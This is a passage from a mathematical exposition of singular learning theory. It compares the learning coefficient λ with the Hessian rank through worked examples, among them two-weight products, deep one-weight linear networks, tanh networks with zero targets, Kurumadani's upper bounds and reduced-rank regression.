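λ is 10/4 = 5/2 at A and 1/2 at B, so B is simpler, even though its Hessian has rank 1 and A's has rank 0. With a million data points, the λ log n penalty is 34.5 at A and 6.9 at B. Apart from constant factors, the posterior probability near B is n², or a trillion, times that near A. Three quartic directions at A would be enough to make its λ larger than B's, since they give λ = 3/4.

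The general bounds show when this can't happen. Let A have rank r_A and let B have a higher rank r_B, with d parameters in both cases. Then λ_A is at most (d + r_A)/4 and λ_B is at least r_B/2, so λ_A is certain to be smaller if

r_B > (d + r_A)/2.

The higher rank must therefore exceed the average of the lower rank and the parameter count. With ten parameters and r_A = 0, B's rank must be at least 6. With a million parameters and r_A = 10,000, it must be more than 505,000.

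No weaker condition on the ranks alone would be enough. Suppose r_B is below the halfway point between r_A and d, A's loss gap has r_A squares and a fourth power in every other parameter, and B's loss gap has only r_B squares. Then λ_A = (d + r_A)/4 > r_B/2 = λ_B. Equal ranks don't settle the order either, because w1² and w1² + w2⁴ both have rank 1 but their coefficients are 1/2 and 3/4.

If the zero set at A is smooth with codimension c_A, then λ_A is at most c_A/2, so r_B > c_A guarantees that λ_A < λ_B. If A is a Morse–Bott minimum, then c_A = r_A, and any higher rank at B is enough. So the minimum with the lower rank can have the larger λ only if it is not Morse–Bott.

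### A line of minima and an isolated point

In an example from Lau and colleagues, the rank gets the order right and the codimension gets it wrong. The model predicts (w1 − 1)(w1² + w2²)²x, where x has a standard normal distribution and the best prediction is zero. Up to a constant factor,

K = (w1 − 1)²(w1² + w2²)⁴.

K is zero along the line w1 = 1 and at the origin. Near a point (1, t) on the line, the second factor is close to (1 + t²)⁴. K is therefore quadratic across the line, so these minima are Morse–Bott with r = 1 and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1, and K is close to the eighth power of the distance from the origin. The region where K is below ε is roughly a disc of radius ε^(1/8) and area πε^(1/4). Hence λ = 1/4, although all second derivatives vanish and r = 0.

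| Minimum | r/2 | λ | c/2 | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point on the line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The origin | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Half the Hessian rank is 0 at the origin, which correctly puts the origin below the line. But λ = 0 would mean that the low-loss area around the origin doesn't shrink with ε and that the log n penalty there is zero, when it is actually ¼ log n. The test r_B > (d + r_A)/2 doesn't guarantee the order here, because both sides equal 1. We also need the fact that K starts at order eight at the origin, which lowers the upper bound on λ there from 1/2 to 1/4, below the line's value of 1/2.

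Counting codimension assigns ½ log n to every direction that leaves the zero set. This gives the correct ½ log n for the line, but log n for the origin, which is four times too much. The origin has more good parameters around it than the line does, which is easy to miss because the line consists entirely of perfect solutions. The strip around the line has width 2√ε/(1 + t²)² at height t, so its total area is only about π√ε, even though the line is infinite. At ε = 10^(−8), the strip has area 0.0003, while the disc around the origin has area 0.03.

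Lau and colleagues also criticise the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant as a measure of complexity. The logarithm is undefined at both kinds of minimum in this example because the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at each.

The posterior concentrates at the origin as n grows. With a uniform prior and density proportional to exp(−nK), the ratio of the mass near the origin to the mass near the line is approximately n^(1/4), or about 32 at a million data points. Lau and colleagues plot this density for n = 5 and n = 100 to illustrate the concentration, but the two regions are barely separated at n = 100. K never exceeds 0.0067 on the straight path from the origin to the line, so the density there never drops below half its peak.

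They also tested whether sampling could recover the two exponents. They generated 1,000 data points, ran a noisy form of gradient descent from the origin and from the point (1, 0.3) on the line, and repeated the experiment 500 times. The estimates clustered around the true values of 1/4 and 1/2, and the average estimate was lower at the origin.

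## A product of two weights

The layers of a network multiply each other's weights, and this can make K rise as a fourth power along a straight line even where the zero set is a smooth curve. The smallest network with this property has two layers of one weight each. It multiplies an input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. If x has mean zero and variance one and the target is tx for some slope t, then

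K = (ab − t)².

### A target slope of one

Take t = 1 and the minimum at a = b = 1. All four entries of the Hessian are 2, its eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and so r = 1. The flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. With a = 1 + s and b = 1 − s, the product ab is 1 − s² and

K = s⁴.

The loss gap w1² + w2⁴ also has one quadratic and one quartic direction, and its λ is 3/4, so λ would seem to be 3/4 here too.

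It is wrong because the straight line leaves the hyperbola ab = 1, on which K is zero, just as a straight line leaves the circular zero set of (w1² + w2² − 1)². To get the right value, take p = ab − 1 and q = a − b as new coordinates. The determinant of their first derivatives is −(a + b), which is −2 at the minimum, so the change of coordinates is invertible nearby. In the new coordinates K = p², so the minimum is Morse–Bott, with λ = r/2 = 1/2.

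Moving along the hyperbola multiplies a by some number and divides b by the same number, which leaves the output unchanged. The nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). These two points compute the same function and have the same r and λ, but their curvature differs by a factor of about 50. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested estimates of λ in ReLU networks, which have a similar rescaling symmetry, and found that rescaling did not change the estimates, provided that the sampler adjusted its step size separately for each direction.

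Products of parameters also occur in older statistical models. Lin (2010) analyzes a 3 × 3 table in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. The table sorts 132 schizophrenic patients by recovery time and by how often relatives visited them. The model assumes two hidden groups of patients, so the probability of each cell is a sum of two products. The model has nine parameters, but the tables it can produce have only seven degrees of freedom, and λ is 7/2 at the best-fitting table. The exact log evidence is −273.2. The approximation with λ = 7/2 gives −275.9, and the classical one with 9/2 gives −280.8.

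### Testing for a removable quartic term

We don't need to know the zero set to find out that the s⁴ is spurious. Write a = 1 + u + v and b = 1 + u − v, so that u is the curved direction and v the flat one. Then

K = (2u + u² − v²)² = 4u² − 4uv² + v⁴ + …

More generally, suppose K starts as αu² + βuv² + γv⁴ with α positive. Completing the square gives

α(u + βv²/(2α))² + (γ − β²/(4α))v⁴.

The second coefficient, γ − β²/(4α), is the true quartic coefficient along the valley floor, where u is about −βv²/(2α). For the network it is 1 − 16/16 = 0. The remaining terms, such as u³, u²v and uv³, can't affect it, because u is of order v² on the floor, which makes these terms of order v⁵ or smaller.

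If the true coefficient is positive, λ = 3/4. If it is negative, the point isn't a local minimum. If it is zero, the quartic term is removable, but λ is 1/2 only if K doesn't rise at any higher order either. The hyperbola guarantees this for the network. If we didn't know this, we would have to repeat the calculation at order six and beyond.

The test extends to any number of directions. Let μi be the nonzero eigenvalues, let qi(v) be the quadratic expression that multiplies ui in the cubic part of K, and let Q(v) be the quartic part of K in the flat directions. The splitting lemma then gives a residual function g that starts with

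Q(v) − Σ qi(v)²/(2μi).

Kurumadani's mixture of two fair coins with a free proportion has a removable term of this kind. Let θ be the bias of one coin, τ the deviation of its proportion from one half, and u the sum of the two coins' biases. His derivatives give

K = (u + 4θτ)² + 8θ⁴ + …

Along u = 0, the quartic part is 16θ²τ² + 8θ⁴. Taking u + 4θτ as a new coordinate removes the first term, because an imbalance in the proportions changes the data in the same way as changing u. The 8θ⁴ term remains, so λ is 3/4.

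The Newton polygon, a standard tool for finding λ, has the same limitation. It represents each term uⁱvʲ by the point (i, j). In the network's loss gap, the terms u², uv² and v⁴ lie on one line, at (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4). The diagonal i = j meets this line at 4/3, and the reciprocal, 3/4, is an upper bound on λ. Lin proves that for sums of squares the bound is exact if the terms along each edge have no common zero at which every coordinate is nonzero. Here the edge gives (2u − v²)², which is zero on a parabola, so the condition fails. For αu² + βuv² + γv⁴, the condition fails exactly when the true quartic coefficient is zero.

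### Two losses with the same Hessian

Now add (a − b)⁴ to the loss. This happens, for example, if the network has a second output (a − b)²x′, where x′ is another independent input with variance one and the target for that output is zero. In the coordinates p and q,

K = p² + q⁴,

so λ = 3/4. The second derivatives of (a − b)⁴ vanish wherever a = b, so the Hessian at (1, 1) is the same matrix as before, with the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The following loss gaps all have this Hessian.

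| Loss gap K | K at a = 1 + s, b = 1 − s | r/2 | λ | c/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² | s⁴ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (ab − 1)² + (a − b)⁶ | s⁴ + 64s⁶ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| (ab − 1)² + (a − b)⁴ | 17s⁴ | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

A formula that uses only the Hessian therefore cannot give λ, even if it uses the whole matrix. Including higher derivatives helps, but no fixed order is always enough, because adding (a − b)^(2k) changes no derivative of order below 2k but raises λ from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(2k).

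The difference is visible even at moderate tolerances. When K = (ab − 1)², the parameters with K below ε and a between 1/2 and 2 form a strip of area 2.77√ε, or 0.028 at ε = 0.0001. When (a − b)⁴ is added to K, the area near (1, 1) is about 1.75ε^(3/4), or 0.0017 at the same ε. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the first area by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 32.

Lin gives a similar pair, (x + y)² and (x + y)² + y⁴, with exponents 1/2 and 3/4. The y⁴ term doesn't affect the Newton polygon of the second function, because in these coordinates the function already contains y², which dominates y⁴ near the origin. Dropping y⁴ for that reason would make λ too low, whereas counting the s⁴ in the network's loss made it too high.

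### A target slope of zero

If the best output is zero, K = a²b² and the zero set consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. Every second derivative of K is zero at the origin, so r = 0.

To find λ, take the square on which both weights lie between −1 and 1, and look first at the quarter where both are positive. The condition K < ε means ab < √ε. If a is below √ε, every b in the quarter satisfies it, which contributes an area of √ε. If a is larger, b must be below √ε/a, and integrating this from a = √ε to a = 1 contributes √ε log(1/√ε). The four quarters together give

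V(ε) = 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε).

Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At the origin, half the Hessian rank is 0, and λ equals the upper bound from the rank, (2 + 0)/4 = 1/2.

At any other point on the axes, such as (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, K is close to a²b², with the factor a² nearly constant. The rank there is 1 and λ is again 1/2, with m = 1. At the origin, where the axes cross, the rank drops to 0 but λ is unchanged. The low-loss region around the origin is larger than the strip around a single line only by a logarithmic factor, so the crossing affects m but not λ. With a million data points, the penalty λ log n is 6.9 at both points, and the term (m − 1) log log n reduces it by 2.6 at the origin.

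The logarithm makes λ hard to estimate at finite tolerance. The last column below gives the apparent exponent, which is the slope of log V against log ε and equals 1/2 − 1/(2 + log 1/ε).

| ε | V(ε) | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 1.32 | 0.35 |
| 10^(−4) | 0.224 | 0.41 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.0316 | 0.44 |
| 10^(−8) | 0.00408 | 0.45 |

The apparent exponent comes within 0.01 of the true one only when ε is below about 10^(−42).

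For a small positive slope t, the hyperbola ab = t stays close to the axes. Once √ε is well below t, the low-loss area in the same square is approximately 4√ε log(1/t). So λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every nonzero t, but the factor 4 log(1/t) grows without limit as t goes to zero. While √ε is well above t, the low-loss region looks like the one for t = 0. A target slope of 0.01 is therefore hard to distinguish from zero by volume until ε falls below about 0.0001.

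Counting symmetries gives the wrong λ at the origin. Away from the origin, rescaling the weights frees one of the two directions, so the count leaves one direction and gives λ = 1/2. Rescaling does not change the weights at the origin, where both are zero, so the same count would leave two directions and give λ = 1. Graziani's theorem on non-maximal rank avoids this case by considering only parameters that no symmetry except the identity leaves fixed.

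### Products of powers

The calculation for a²b² extends to every loss gap that is a single product of even powers,

K = w1^(2k₁) w2^(2k₂) … wd^(2k_d).

By the equivalent definition, −λ is the value of s at which the integral of K^s first diverges as s decreases from zero. On the cube where every weight lies between −1 and 1, the integral is a product of factors 2/(2k_j s + 1), one for each weight that appears in K. Each factor is finite only for s above −1/(2k_j), so the factor for the weight with the highest power diverges first. Therefore λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of weights that share this value.

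Lau and colleagues illustrate the volume law with K = w1²w2⁴, the loss gap of a network with output w1w2²x and a best output of zero. The rule gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1. On the square,

V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2),

and the second term becomes negligible as ε shrinks. For the *sum* w1² + w2⁴ the exponents add to 3/4, because both terms must be small. In a product it is enough for one factor to be small, and the factor with the smaller exponent determines λ.

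The two lines in the zero set of w1²w2⁴ have different coefficients:

| Minimum | r/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w1 = 0, w2 ≠ 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w2 = 0, w1 ≠ 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The origin | 0 | 1/4 |

K is zero on both lines, but as Kurumadani points out, its derivatives need not behave the same way on both. The coefficient for the whole model is the smallest one anywhere on the zero set, so we can't find it by checking only a typical point on the line w1 = 0, even though the Hessian gives the correct λ there.

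The coefficient λ also depends on the target. In Graziani's network b·a^p·x^p, λ is 1/(2p) for a zero target and 1/2 for any nonzero target. The smallest two-layer linear network is the case p = 1, where λ is 1/2 for every target and only the multiplicity m depends on whether the target is zero.

Restricting the weights can raise λ. An example of Lin's implies that restricting w1²w2⁴ to 0 ≤ w1 ≤ w2 raises λ at the origin from 1/4 to 1/3. This restriction removes all of the line w2 = 0 except the origin, and that line gave the lower value. With 0 ≤ w2 ≤ w1, part of the line remains and λ is still 1/4.

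Single products also matter for losses that don't look like products. By Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, suitable substitutions turn any analytic K into products of powers, each multiplied by a nonzero function. As in the substitution for w1² + w2⁴, the volume element gains factors w_j^(h_j), which change the candidates for λ from 1/(2k_j) to (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Algebraic geometry defines λ in general as the smallest of these fractions over all the resulting products, so λ is always rational. The substitutions are hard to find, and Lin notes that his statistical problems were too big for the available software.

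### Many layers of one weight

Layers in a deep linear network normally contain matrices, the case that Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, examines, but one weight per layer is enough to separate depth from rank. With D layers the output is w1w2…wDx, and

K = (w1w2…wD − t)².

If t is not zero, no weight is zero at a minimum, so changing any one weight changes the output at first order. The Hessian has rank r = 1, the zero set is a smooth surface of codimension 1, and λ = r/2 = 1/2 at any depth.

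If t is zero, K is the product of all the wj². The rule for products gives λ = 1/2 and m = D at the origin, which is the largest multiplicity possible with D parameters. Where exactly j of the weights are zero, λ is still 1/2 and m = j. The Hessian rank is 1 if j = 1 and 0 otherwise.

For D ≥ 2, the Hessian at the origin shows only that λ lies between 0 and D/4. With 100 layers the upper limit is 25, while the true value is 1/2. Two other facts each lower the upper limit to 1/2. K has order 2D at the origin, which gives a bound of D/(2D) = 1/2. The zero set also contains the surface w1 = 0, which has codimension 1 and so gives the same bound.

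Depth does change the volume at any tolerance that a computer could reach. On the cube with every weight between −1 and 1, repeating the integration for two weights gives

V(ε) = 2^D √ε (1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2! + … + ℓ^(D−1)/(D−1)!), where ℓ = ½ log 1/ε.

At ε = 10^(−6), the values are as follows.

| D | r/2 at the origin | λ | m | Upper bound from rank | Share of the cube with K < ε | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
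| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.8% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 10 | 5/2 | 84% | 0.06 |

With ten layers, most of the cube has a loss gap below ε = 10^(−6), because a product of ten numbers between −1 and 1 is usually tiny. Shrinking ε slightly removes very little of this region, so measuring the exponent at this tolerance would wrongly suggest that λ falls towards zero with depth. Only m changes with depth. The apparent exponent for ten layers doesn't reach 0.45 until ε is about 10^(−77).

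Several two-layer products side by side show how far half the rank can vary when λ does not. Suppose a network has N independent inputs and gives each its own pair of weights, so that the output is the sum of all the aibixi and

K = (a1b1 − t1)² + … + (aNbN − tN)².

The pairs share no weights, so their coefficients add. Each pair contributes 1/2 whether or not its target slope is zero, so λ = N/2.

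If there are 100 inputs and the target uses only ten, each of the ten pairs with a nonzero slope adds 1 to the rank. Each of the other 90 pairs adds 1 if only one of its weights is zero and 0 if both are. The same function therefore has minima with ranks from 10 to 100. Half the rank varies from 5 to 50, while λ is 50 at all of them. By Lin's rule for sums, m is 1 plus the number of pairs in which both weights are zero, so it reaches 91 at the minimum with rank 10. With a million data points, λ log n is 691 at all these minima, and the log log n term subtracts 236 at the minimum with rank 10 and nothing at those with rank 100.

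## A tanh network that should output zero

Most networks put a nonlinear activation function between their layers. The smallest family with one has a single input x, p hidden units and a single output,

f(x) = a1 tanh(b1x) + … + ap tanh(bpx).

Each of the p hidden units has an input weight b_i and an output weight a_i, so d = 2p. Suppose the target is zero, so that K is proportional to the average of f(x)², and that x is bounded with a positive density near zero. Then K = 0 at many parameter values, for example when all the output weights are zero, when all the input weights are zero, or when two units cancel and the rest output zero. When all the weights are zero, every second derivative of K vanishes, so r = 0, and the general bounds put λ between 0 and p/2.

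### From tanh to sums of powers

Near zero, tanh z = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …, so

f(x) = S1x − S3x³/3 + 2S5x⁵/15 − …, where Sk = a1b1^k + … + apbp^k.

The Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers. With one unit, S1 = ab, S3 = ab³ and so on. Each term contains the factor ab, so K is (ab)² times a positive function. At the origin, λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as for the product of two weights.

With two units, S1 and S3 have no common factor, but they determine all the later sums. For example,

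S5 = (b1² + b2²)S3 − b1²b2²S1.

Near the origin the coefficients b1² + b2² and b1²b2² are small, so S5 adds only a small correction to the effects of S1 and S3. Since x and x³ are linearly independent, these two effects can't cancel each other. K therefore lies between two constant multiples of

S1² + S3² = (a1b1 + a2b2)² + (a1b1³ + a2b2³)²,

which has the same λ.

In general, if every function in each of two lists is a combination of the functions in the other, with analytic coefficients, then the sums of squares of the two lists have the same λ (Aoyagi, 2008, *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*). This is because each sum is at most a constant times the other. For p hidden units, the first p odd sums, S1 to S(2p−1), are enough.

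### Resolving the two-unit loss

As with w1² + w2⁴, we can change variables to write the loss as a power of one variable times a simpler factor, as long as we keep track of the volume element.

**Replace b2 by a ratio.** By swapping the two units if necessary, we can assume that |b2| ≤ |b1|. Write b2 = b1t, with t between −1 and 1. For a fixed b1, a step dt in the ratio moves b2 by b1dt, so db1 db2 becomes |b1| db1 dt. The two sums become

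S1 = b1(a1 + a2t) and S3 = b1³(a1 + a2t³).

Geometers call this substitution a blow-up. It replaces the single point b1 = b2 = 0 with a line of ratios t, and so separates the directions from which (b1, b2) can approach zero.

**Straighten the first sum.** Use u = a1 + a2t in place of a1. This only shifts a1 by an amount that depends on the other variables, so the volume element doesn't change. Now S1 = b1u and

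S3 = b1³u − b1³q, where q = a2t(1 − t²).

The term b1³u is b1² times S1, so by Aoyagi's rule we can drop it. What remains is

b1²(u² + b1⁴q²).

**Compare u with b1².** Where |u| ≤ b1², write u = b1²v, with v between −1 and 1. This multiplies the volume element by another b1², for a total of |b1|³, and the loss becomes

b1⁶(v² + q²).

The integral of its s-th power contains |b1|^(6s+3), which is integrable near zero only if 6s + 3 > −1, or s > −2/3. The other factor, v² + q², has exponent 1, with 1/2 from v² and 1/2 from q² because q² is a product of squares. As s decreases, the integral over b1 diverges first, so the exponent in this region is 2/3.

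In the remaining region, where |u| > b1², the term b1⁴q² is smaller than u², so the loss is close to b1²u². It is below ε when |b1| < √ε/|u|, and the region itself requires |b1| < √|u|. Integrating the volume factor |b1| up to the smaller of these limits gives the smaller of |u| and ε/u², which are equal at |u| = ε^(1/3). Integrating this over u gives about 3ε^(2/3), so the exponent is again 2/3.

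So λ = 2/3 and m = 1 at the origin, while r/2 = 0 and d/2 = 2. If the activation were linear, only S1 would matter and λ would be 1/2, so the cubic term of tanh adds 1/6.

The calculation also shows that most low-loss parameters have input weights of size about ε^(1/6), which makes the cubic sum smaller than √ε whatever the output weights are. The remaining condition, on S1, requires a1 + a2t to be within about ε^(1/3) of zero and leaves the output weights otherwise free. At ε = 10^(−6), the input weights can be as large as 0.1, and a1 + a2t has to be within about 0.01 of zero.

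### The formula for any number of hidden units

The same trade-off gives λ for larger p. Let all the input weights have size about δ, with their ratios bounded away from 0 and ±1. Then S1 is δ times a linear combination of the output weights, S3 is δ³ times another, and so on. The loss is below ε when each sum is below about √ε, so the k-th condition confines one combination of output weights to a width of √ε/δ^(2k−1). If this width exceeds the size of the neighbourhood, the condition has no effect.

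Now halve δ. The volume available to the input weights falls by a factor of 2^p. If k conditions are still in force, the widths that they allow grow by factors of 2, 8, 32 and so on up to 2^(2k−1), and the product of these is 2^(k²), since 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². Smaller input weights therefore give more volume as long as k² is greater than p. As δ shrinks, the conditions with the highest powers drop out one by one. The gain ends when i conditions are left, where i is the whole part of √p. At that point δ = ε^(1/(4i+2)) and the volume is proportional to ε^(i/2) δ^(p−i²), which gives the exponent

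λ = (p + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

This argument shows only that λ can't be larger than this value, since it measures one part of the low-loss region. Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula for this network gives exactly this value. The formula is a special case of a theorem in Aoyagi (2010), *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, which covers any number of outputs and other activation functions. The theorem gives m = 2 when p is a perfect square and m = 1 otherwise. When p = i², halving δ leaves the volume unchanged over a range of sizes, and adding up the contributions from that range produces the logarithm.

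| p | r/2 at the origin | λ at the origin | m | Upper bound from the rank, p/2 | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 3/2 | 2 | 9/2 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

When the number of hidden units p is a perfect square, λ is √p/2. Half the Hessian rank is zero at every width, so it does not reflect this growth, while the upper bound grows much faster than λ. Going from 100 hidden units to 101 adds two weights but raises λ by only 1/42.

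In wide networks, this exponent applies only at extremely small tolerances ε. With 100 hidden units, the typical input weight in the low-loss region falls to 0.1 only when ε is about 10^(−40). At ε = 10^(−6) it is still about 0.7, which is too large for the leading terms of tanh's power series to dominate.

### Other minima of the same network

Suppose instead that all the output weights are zero and the input weights are nonzero, with distinct absolute values. The first derivative of the output with respect to ai is tanh(bix), and these p functions are linearly independent. The derivatives with respect to the input weights contain a factor ai and vanish. The Hessian therefore has rank p. Nearby, the output is zero only if all the output weights are zero, so the zero set is smooth with codimension p. The minimum is Morse–Bott, with

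λ = r/2 = p/2.

Aoyagi's theorem gives the same value. With 100 hidden units, the coefficient λ is 50 at such a minimum and 5 at the origin, although the network outputs zero at both. With a million data points, λ log n is 691 at the first minimum and 69 at the origin.

No minimum of this network has a smaller λ than the origin. Multiplying all the weights of a minimum w* by a positive number κ multiplies each sum Sk by κ^(k+1). Sums that were zero remain zero, so κw* is also a minimum. The first p odd sums determine λ at every minimum, and rescaling them by positive constants does not change λ, so λ is the same at κw* as at w*. As κ shrinks to zero, κw* approaches the origin. Since λ at a minimum is never larger than at minima sufficiently close to it, λ at the origin is at most λ at w*. The Hessian rank is also the same for all positive κ, but it drops to 0 at κ = 0.

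The argument depends on the target being zero. For a nonzero target, multiplying the weights by κ would change an output that was already correct.

The smallest λ on the zero set also determines how well the network predicts. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states that the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about λ/n for large n. If the prior covers the origin, a network with 100 hidden units has an expected error of about 5/n, compared with 100/n in the classical theory.

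With two hidden units, the minima already include two kinds that have the same rank but different coefficients.

| Minimum with p = 2 | r/2 | λ | Upper bound from the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b1 = b2 = 0; a1 and a2 nonzero, different sizes | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/4 |
| a1 = a2 = 0; b1 = b2 ≠ 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/4 |
| a1 = a2 = 0; b1 and b2 nonzero, different sizes | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |

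In the second row, we can use u = a1b1 + a2b2 as a coordinate in place of b1. On the surface u = 0, the cubic sum is a nonzero multiple of b2³, so K behaves like u² + b2⁶ and λ = 1/2 + 1/6. Because K grows only as the sixth power along the flat direction that leaves the zero set, half the Hessian rank is 1/6 less than λ.

In the third row, the two units have the same input weight. K behaves like (a1 + a2)² + a2²(b1 − b2)², because the output depends on the total output weight and, if that is zero, on the difference between the units. Each term contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. Only the first contributes to the Hessian, so half the Hessian rank is 1/2 less than the learning coefficient.

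### An upper bound for wider three-layer networks

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to any number of inputs and outputs and to nonzero targets. Kurumadani's earlier formulas apply where the zero set is smooth, while the new formula also applies where several pieces of the zero set meet, as they do at the origin of the tanh network.

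Suppose that the target is itself a network with H* hidden units, and that the trained network has H. Consider the minimum where H* units match the target and the other H − H* units, the spare ones, have all their weights set to zero. The bound has the form

λ ≤ r/2 + (a term for the spare units).

Here r is the rank of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's distribution is to small changes in the parameters. When the model reproduces the true distribution, this matrix is the Hessian of K, so r is the Hessian rank. With N inputs and M outputs, r = (M + N)H*, the number of weights in the matched units. Adding spare units therefore does not change r/2, although it can raise λ.

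Kurumadani describes the second term, which accounts for the spare units, as half the largest number of items that can be selected under two limits. The sizes of the items can add up to at most N(H − H*), the number of spare input weights, and there can be at most M(H − H*) items, the number of spare output weights. The possible sizes are the powers in the activation function's Taylor series at zero. For each power, there is one item of that size for every pair of an output and a product of inputs of that degree. The smallest items are selected first, and a fraction of the last one may be included.

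With one input and one output, the bound counts conditions on S1, S3, S5 and so on. For tanh, the powers of δ in these conditions are 1, 3, 5, …, and each condition uses that much of a limited total. With a zero target and two hidden units, the total is 2. The first condition uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the second condition, which needs 3. The bound is therefore half of 4/3, or 2/3. An activation function with lower powers has a higher bound, as the following values for four spare units and a zero target show.

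| Activation function | Prices | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|---|
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 7/6 |
| Swish, GELU | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | 9/8 |
| tanh, sine, arctangent | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1 |

The first and third values are exact, by Aoyagi's theorem.

Consider a tanh network with two inputs, one output and seven hidden units, whose target is zero. It has 14 input weights and 7 output weights. The two inputs are terms of degree 1, and their four cubic products are terms of degree 3. The degrees of these six terms add up to 14, the number of input weights, so λ is at most half the number of terms, which is 3. The Hessian rank alone would allow any value from 0 to 21/4.

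Kurumadani works through a case with the nonzero target tanh x, using a network with one input, one output and four tanh units. One unit matches the target and three are spare, so r = 2 and d = 8. A total weight of 3 allows one item of weight 1 and two thirds of an item of weight 3, which contribute 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The bound is therefore 1 + 5/6 = 11/6, compared with 5/2 from the rank. He confirms this value with a longer version of the two-unit calculation. In the region that determines the result, K contains the sixth power of one variable and the volume element contains its tenth power, which gives (10 + 1)/6.

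For this target, another minimum has a smaller coefficient than the one with zero weights. It gives each spare unit the same input weight as the matched unit and an output weight of zero. The rank is again 2, but the item sizes are now 2, 3, 4 and so on, because adjusting the matched unit can cancel the lower-order effects. The capacity of 3 holds one item of size 2 and a third of an item of size 3, so the bound is 1 + (1 + 1/3)/2 = 5/3, which is below 11/6. Aoyagi's theorem shows that both values are exact, so the two minima have the same parameter count, function and Hessian rank but different coefficients. The copied weights give the smaller coefficient when there are fewer than nine spare units and the larger one when there are more than nine. At nine the coefficients are equal, since 2 + 3 + 4 = 1 + 3 + 5.

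The theorem requires an analytic activation function that is zero at zero, which rules out ReLU and the logistic sigmoid in its usual form. It also requires certain functions of the input to be linearly independent. For non-polynomial activation functions, Kurumadani shows that they are independent if the inputs have a positive density near the origin and the target's units have nonzero input weights, no two of which are equal up to sign. For polynomial activation functions in general, his result covers only a zero target.

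The proof gives only an upper bound because it leaves out the input weights for which the conditions on the output weights are dependent. The bound is exact if the conditions are independent for all nonzero input weights. For two tanh units, they are dependent when t is 0 or ±1, where q is zero for every a2. The calculation above included those ratios, and the exponent is no smaller there.

For tanh networks with one input, the smaller of the two bounds agrees with the exact coefficient that Aoyagi had already found for the whole network. Fewer exact values are known for networks with more inputs. In 2008 Aoyagi reported them for any number of inputs and outputs, but only for networks with at most two hidden units.

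The bound can also be loose. Kurumadani compares it with the known value for a network with identity activation, whose output is a product of two matrices applied to the input. With four inputs, four hidden units, four outputs and a zero target, the bound at the origin is 8, which is no better than the bound from the rank, while the exact value is 6. In this network the omitted input weights, which form matrices of less than full rank, do lower the exponent.

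## Products of matrices in linear networks

Replacing the two weights of the network abx with matrices gives a two-layer linear network. With N inputs, h hidden units and M outputs, it computes UVx, where V is an h × N matrix and U is an M × h matrix, so it has d = h(M + N) parameters. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because it is linear regression with several outputs and a coefficient matrix UV whose rank can't exceed h. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The Hessian rank and λ both have exact formulas for all N, h and M.

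Suppose the target is Tx, where T has rank q ≤ h. If no nontrivial linear combination of the inputs is always zero, K lies between two positive constant multiples of ‖UV − T‖², the sum of the squared entries of UV − T. We can therefore use ‖UV − T‖² as the loss gap without changing r or λ.

### The Hessian rank

At a minimum, UV = T. Adding a small matrix A to U and a small matrix B to V changes the product by

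AV + UB + AB.

The last term is of second order, so it enters K only at third and fourth order. The quadratic part of K is ‖AV + UB‖², and r is the dimension of the space of matrices of the form AV + UB.

In a matrix AV, each of the M rows can be any combination of the rows of V, which gives M × rank V dimensions. In a matrix UB, each of the N columns can be any combination of the columns of U, which gives N × rank U. The two spaces overlap in the matrices that satisfy both conditions, and these have rank U × rank V dimensions. Subtracting the overlap gives

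r = M·rank V + N·rank U − rank U·rank V.

The target's rank q limits the values the formula can take, although q does not appear in it. Both matrices must have rank at least q, and their ranks can add up to at most h + q. Within these limits, the same network can compute the same function at minima with different Hessian ranks.

### What the spare hidden units add

The network needs only q hidden units to fit the target. At a minimum where U and V both have rank q, we can choose the hidden axes so that the k = h − q spare units have zero input and output weights. We can also choose the input and output axes so that T copies the first q inputs to the first q outputs and maps the rest to zero.

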